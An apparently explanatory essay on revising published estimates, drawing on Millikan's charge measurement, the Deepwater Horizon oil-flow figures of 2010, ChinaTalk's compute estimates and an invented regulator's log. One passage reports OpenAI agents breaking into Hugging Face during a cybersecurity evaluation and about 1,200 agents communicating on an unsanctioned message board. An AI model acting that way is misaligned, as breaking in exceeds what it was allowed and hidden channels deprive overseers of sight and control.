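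The record supports only part of Feynman's story. Millikan's value was about 0.6% too low, and he was much too confident in it. But the recommended value rose almost entirely in the 1930s, after physicists had obtained higher values using X-rays and remeasured the viscosity of air. It had not crept upward before then, and was slightly lower in 1929 than in 1917.

The delay may also have had causes other than anchoring. Birge's 1929 value relied heavily on Millikan's own data, so it contained the same viscosity error. Some experimenters may have discarded high results, as Feynman believed, but we can't tell that from a series of recommended values.

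### The oil-flow estimates of 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left BP's Macondo well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. Official estimates of the leak rose about sixtyfold in just over three months. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, traces where each figure came from.

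| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently a figure from BP, without supporting documents |
| 28 April | Up to 5,000 | One government scientist's rough calculation |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000, possibly 25,000 | Video of the leak, aerial images and oil collected |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Pooled ranges from six experts |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | New pressure readings, with video and sonar |
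| 2 August | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure in the cap that closed the well, with a model of the reservoir |

The estimate of "up to 1,000" was itself an increase from 23 April, when a Coast Guard admiral had said that no oil was leaking, although nobody had yet inspected the riser, the broken pipe that had connected the well to the rig.

The estimate of 5,000 came from a one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The scientist assumed that oil and gas were leaving a hole 40 cm wide at 15 cm a second, and that half of the mixture was oil:

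π × 20² × 15 × 0.5 ≈ 9,400 cubic centimetres of oil a second

That is about 5,100 barrels a day. The note's range for the speed, 7 to 30 cm a second, implies 2,400 to 10,200 barrels a day. It left out a second leak, which researchers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution later estimated at 18,500 barrels a day.

The scientist called the result very rough and wanted to warn officials that the leak was several times larger than 1,000 barrels a day. The officials announced that it "could be as much as 5,000 barrels" and kept that figure for a month. Their wording turned a rough central estimate into an upper limit. Publishing the note's range would have been more honest, but the true flow was about six times the range's upper end.

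By 23 April, the Coast Guard and NOAA had already received a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, far above the published estimate of 5,000. If an official had given the bottom of that range only a 10% chance (an invented figure) and 5,000 the remaining 90%, the expected flow would have been 0.1 × 64,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 10,900 barrels a day, more than twice the published estimate.

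Outside scientists also came much closer to the actual flow rate. BP released a 30-second video of the riser on 12 May, and within a day three of them had produced estimates that implied 10,000 to 50,000 barrels of oil a day. After BP released video of the second leak, one of the three, Steven Wereley, told Congress on 19 May that the total was about 50,000. The official estimate stayed at 5,000 for another eight days.

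When the government did raise its estimate, it mislabelled the new one. Its press release was titled *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing*, but the video team's 12,000 to 25,000 consisted of its members' minimum estimates. The Flow Rate Technical Group's *FRTG Summary Preliminary Report*, published a few days later, called it a "range of lower bounds". Some members had also estimated maximums above 50,000, but the government did not release them. In June, the Woods Hole team's much higher preliminary figure for oil and gas together attracted no media attention, apparently because the team gave it in cubic metres per second.

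### What the low figures did to the response

Responders told the commission's staff that they had planned the clean-up for a worst case from the start, and the staff could not show that the low estimates had harmed it. The attempts to stop the leak were different. The staff's second draft, *Stopping the Spill*, describes how BP tried in early May to place a steel dome over the larger leak and pipe the oil to a ship. BP predicted this would capture about 85% of the oil, but the ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day, about 25% of the true flow.

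An icy mixture of gas and water clogged the dome before BP could put it in place. Government officials thought the large flow helped the ice form so quickly. But BP had no larger ship available, so a better estimate might not have changed the plan.

The stronger evidence of harm comes from the "top kill" of 26 to 28 May, when BP pumped heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. BP's head of engineering recalled that this was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. Government engineers had modelled the operation with a flow of 5,000 barrels a day. One contractor thought the flow rate made no difference, but the staff found nobody else who agreed.

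After the top kill failed, BP thought that mud had probably escaped through damaged parts of the well's casing. In that case, capping the well could have forced oil into the surrounding rock, so BP and the government dropped their plan to cap it and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the flow had been too strong for the mud. BP closed the well with a cap on 15 July. An accurate estimate of the flow might have led BP to try this earlier, though nobody can say how much earlier.

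In its final recommendations of January 2011, the commission wrote cautiously that the low estimates "appear to have impeded" the planning and analysis of these efforts, especially the top kill. It also wanted the government to have its own experts in measuring leaks and to require companies to hand over the necessary data.

### What they did to trust

The commission's staff concluded that the low estimates made the government seem not fully competent or not fully candid. Officials kept saying they were preparing for a worst case without saying how large it was. People told the staff that the White House budget office had refused NOAA's request to publish its worst-case models.

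The government disputed that it had hidden the danger. In a statement quoted in NPR's *White House Suppressed Oil Flow Estimates, Federal Commission Reports* (2010), NOAA and the budget office pointed out that senior officials had publicly mentioned a worst case above 100,000 barrels a day in early May. That is a fair point, but the public still had official estimates of 5,000 and over 100,000 barrels a day, with no indication of how likely either was.

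The government made a similar mistake in August, when it published a breakdown of where the oil had gone. It listed 26% of the oil as remaining, based on a calculation that officials had designed to help clean-up crews. A White House adviser said on television that more than three-quarters was "gone", but that included oil that had dissolved or dispersed in the water, some of which might still have been there. The published percentages had no uncertainty intervals, although only one of the seven categories was measured directly.

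Even the final total was contested. The government put it at 4.9 million barrels, and its peer-reviewed report of March 2011 kept the margin of about 10%, according to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies*. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (McNutt, Camilli and colleagues, 2011) also arrived at about 5 million, though McNutt had led the government's group. BP, whose fines depended on the total, argued that the government's figure was 20 to 50% too high. In 2015, a federal judge settled on 4.0 million, below the government's range.

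### Two figures about AI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The first accounts mentioned two models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had taken part. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task, and one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. Both figures can therefore be right, and the increase from two to 700 comes mostly from counting agents instead of models.

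The first accounts could still mislead readers into picturing two attackers and missing how much coordination was involved. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented more than a third of China's AI compute from data centres abroad. In November, it lowered the estimate to about a fifth and said that it was using a new model of Chinese compute. Naming the new method was good practice, because readers might otherwise have thought that Chinese companies were renting much less than before. In fact, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents of capacity added between January and October at overseas sites whose tenants are probably Chinese.

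Readers would need the new model's estimate for April to separate the effect of the new method from real change. If that estimate were 22% (an invented figure), compared with the old model's 35%, the new method would account for 13 points of the fall and real change for the other 2.

ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips make up a third of the Chinese compute that companies can use to train the most advanced models. April's figure of "more than a third" was a share of all Chinese AI compute. A reader who missed that difference would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

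### The case for starting low

There are reasonable arguments for publishing a low figure first. A regulator that overstates a danger may impose needless restrictions, and people may ignore its next warning. A low figure based only on confirmed cases is also easier to defend if a company disputes it.

Scientists' initial estimates may be low even when no one intends to reassure the public. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and moderation. They pointed to effects of warming that major assessments had underpredicted, though they acknowledged some overpredictions. Their cases suggest that this tendency exists but don't show how strong it is.

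Publishing only what is confirmed is sound if the publisher calls the figure a minimum. The video team in 2010 had a good reason not to give a maximum, because its members thought the footage was too poor to support a reliable one. The government could have said "at least 12,000 barrels a day, and we cannot yet say how much more".

Avoiding alarm is a weaker reason to publish a low figure. An agency that fears a false alarm can publish a wide range, which seems to reduce trust only slightly, or say that it has no reliable estimate yet. If it publishes a figure lower than it believes, engineers and other agencies may plan around it, and readers who later learn the agency's actual estimate have good reason to distrust the next figure it publishes.

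### Publishing a figure that may change

A publisher should first say exactly what the number measures and whether it is a minimum, a most likely value, a median or a mean. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* gives an example from October 2005, when researchers asked experts how likely bird flu was to become an "efficient human-to-human transmitter". The researchers defined this as the ability to spread through at least two generations of human cases and set a three-year limit, so anyone could later check the answers.

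The publisher should also give an interval and check how often its past intervals contained the true value. Suppose its 90% intervals did so only 70% of the time. In a bell curve, the middle 70% reaches 1.04 standard deviations either side of the centre and the middle 90% reaches 1.645, so the intervals should be 1.645 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.6, times as wide. For a quantity such as compute, the widening applies to the logarithm, so an interval of a factor of two either side of the estimate becomes a factor of 2^1.6, or about three.

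Saying in advance what would change the estimate also helps. In April 2010, officials could have announced that the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day depended on a guess about the oil's speed, left out the second leak, and would need revising once video was available. The public would then have expected a new figure when the video came out on 12 May.

Finally, the publisher should keep a dated log that distinguishes revisions due to growth in the quantity itself from those due to new evidence or changes of method. Here is an invented example of an entry in a regulator's log.

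| Item | Entry for 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and available in the EU on this date |
| Estimate | 62 (expected value; 90% interval 50–80) |
| Confirmed minimum | 41 models notified by their developers |
| Previous estimate | 45 on 1 June 2026 (90% interval 36–60) |
| New method | +3: heavily modified models now count separately |
| New evidence | +5: cloud records showed that some older models used more compute than expected |
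| Growth | +9: models released since June |
| What would change it | Records from two more cloud companies, due in February, which could add or remove up to six models |

To calculate the three changes, the regulator first applies the new counting rule to June's data, which raises the June estimate from 45 to 48. Adding what it has since learned about the models available in June raises the estimate to 53, and the nine later releases bring the total to 62. Under the definition the regulator was using in June, the original estimate was only five models too low, and the true figure was well within the published interval. Without this breakdown, critics could say that the estimate was 17 too low.

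An auditor applying Nordhaus's test to the log should use only the entries for new evidence, because the other two kinds of change do not correct the earlier estimate.
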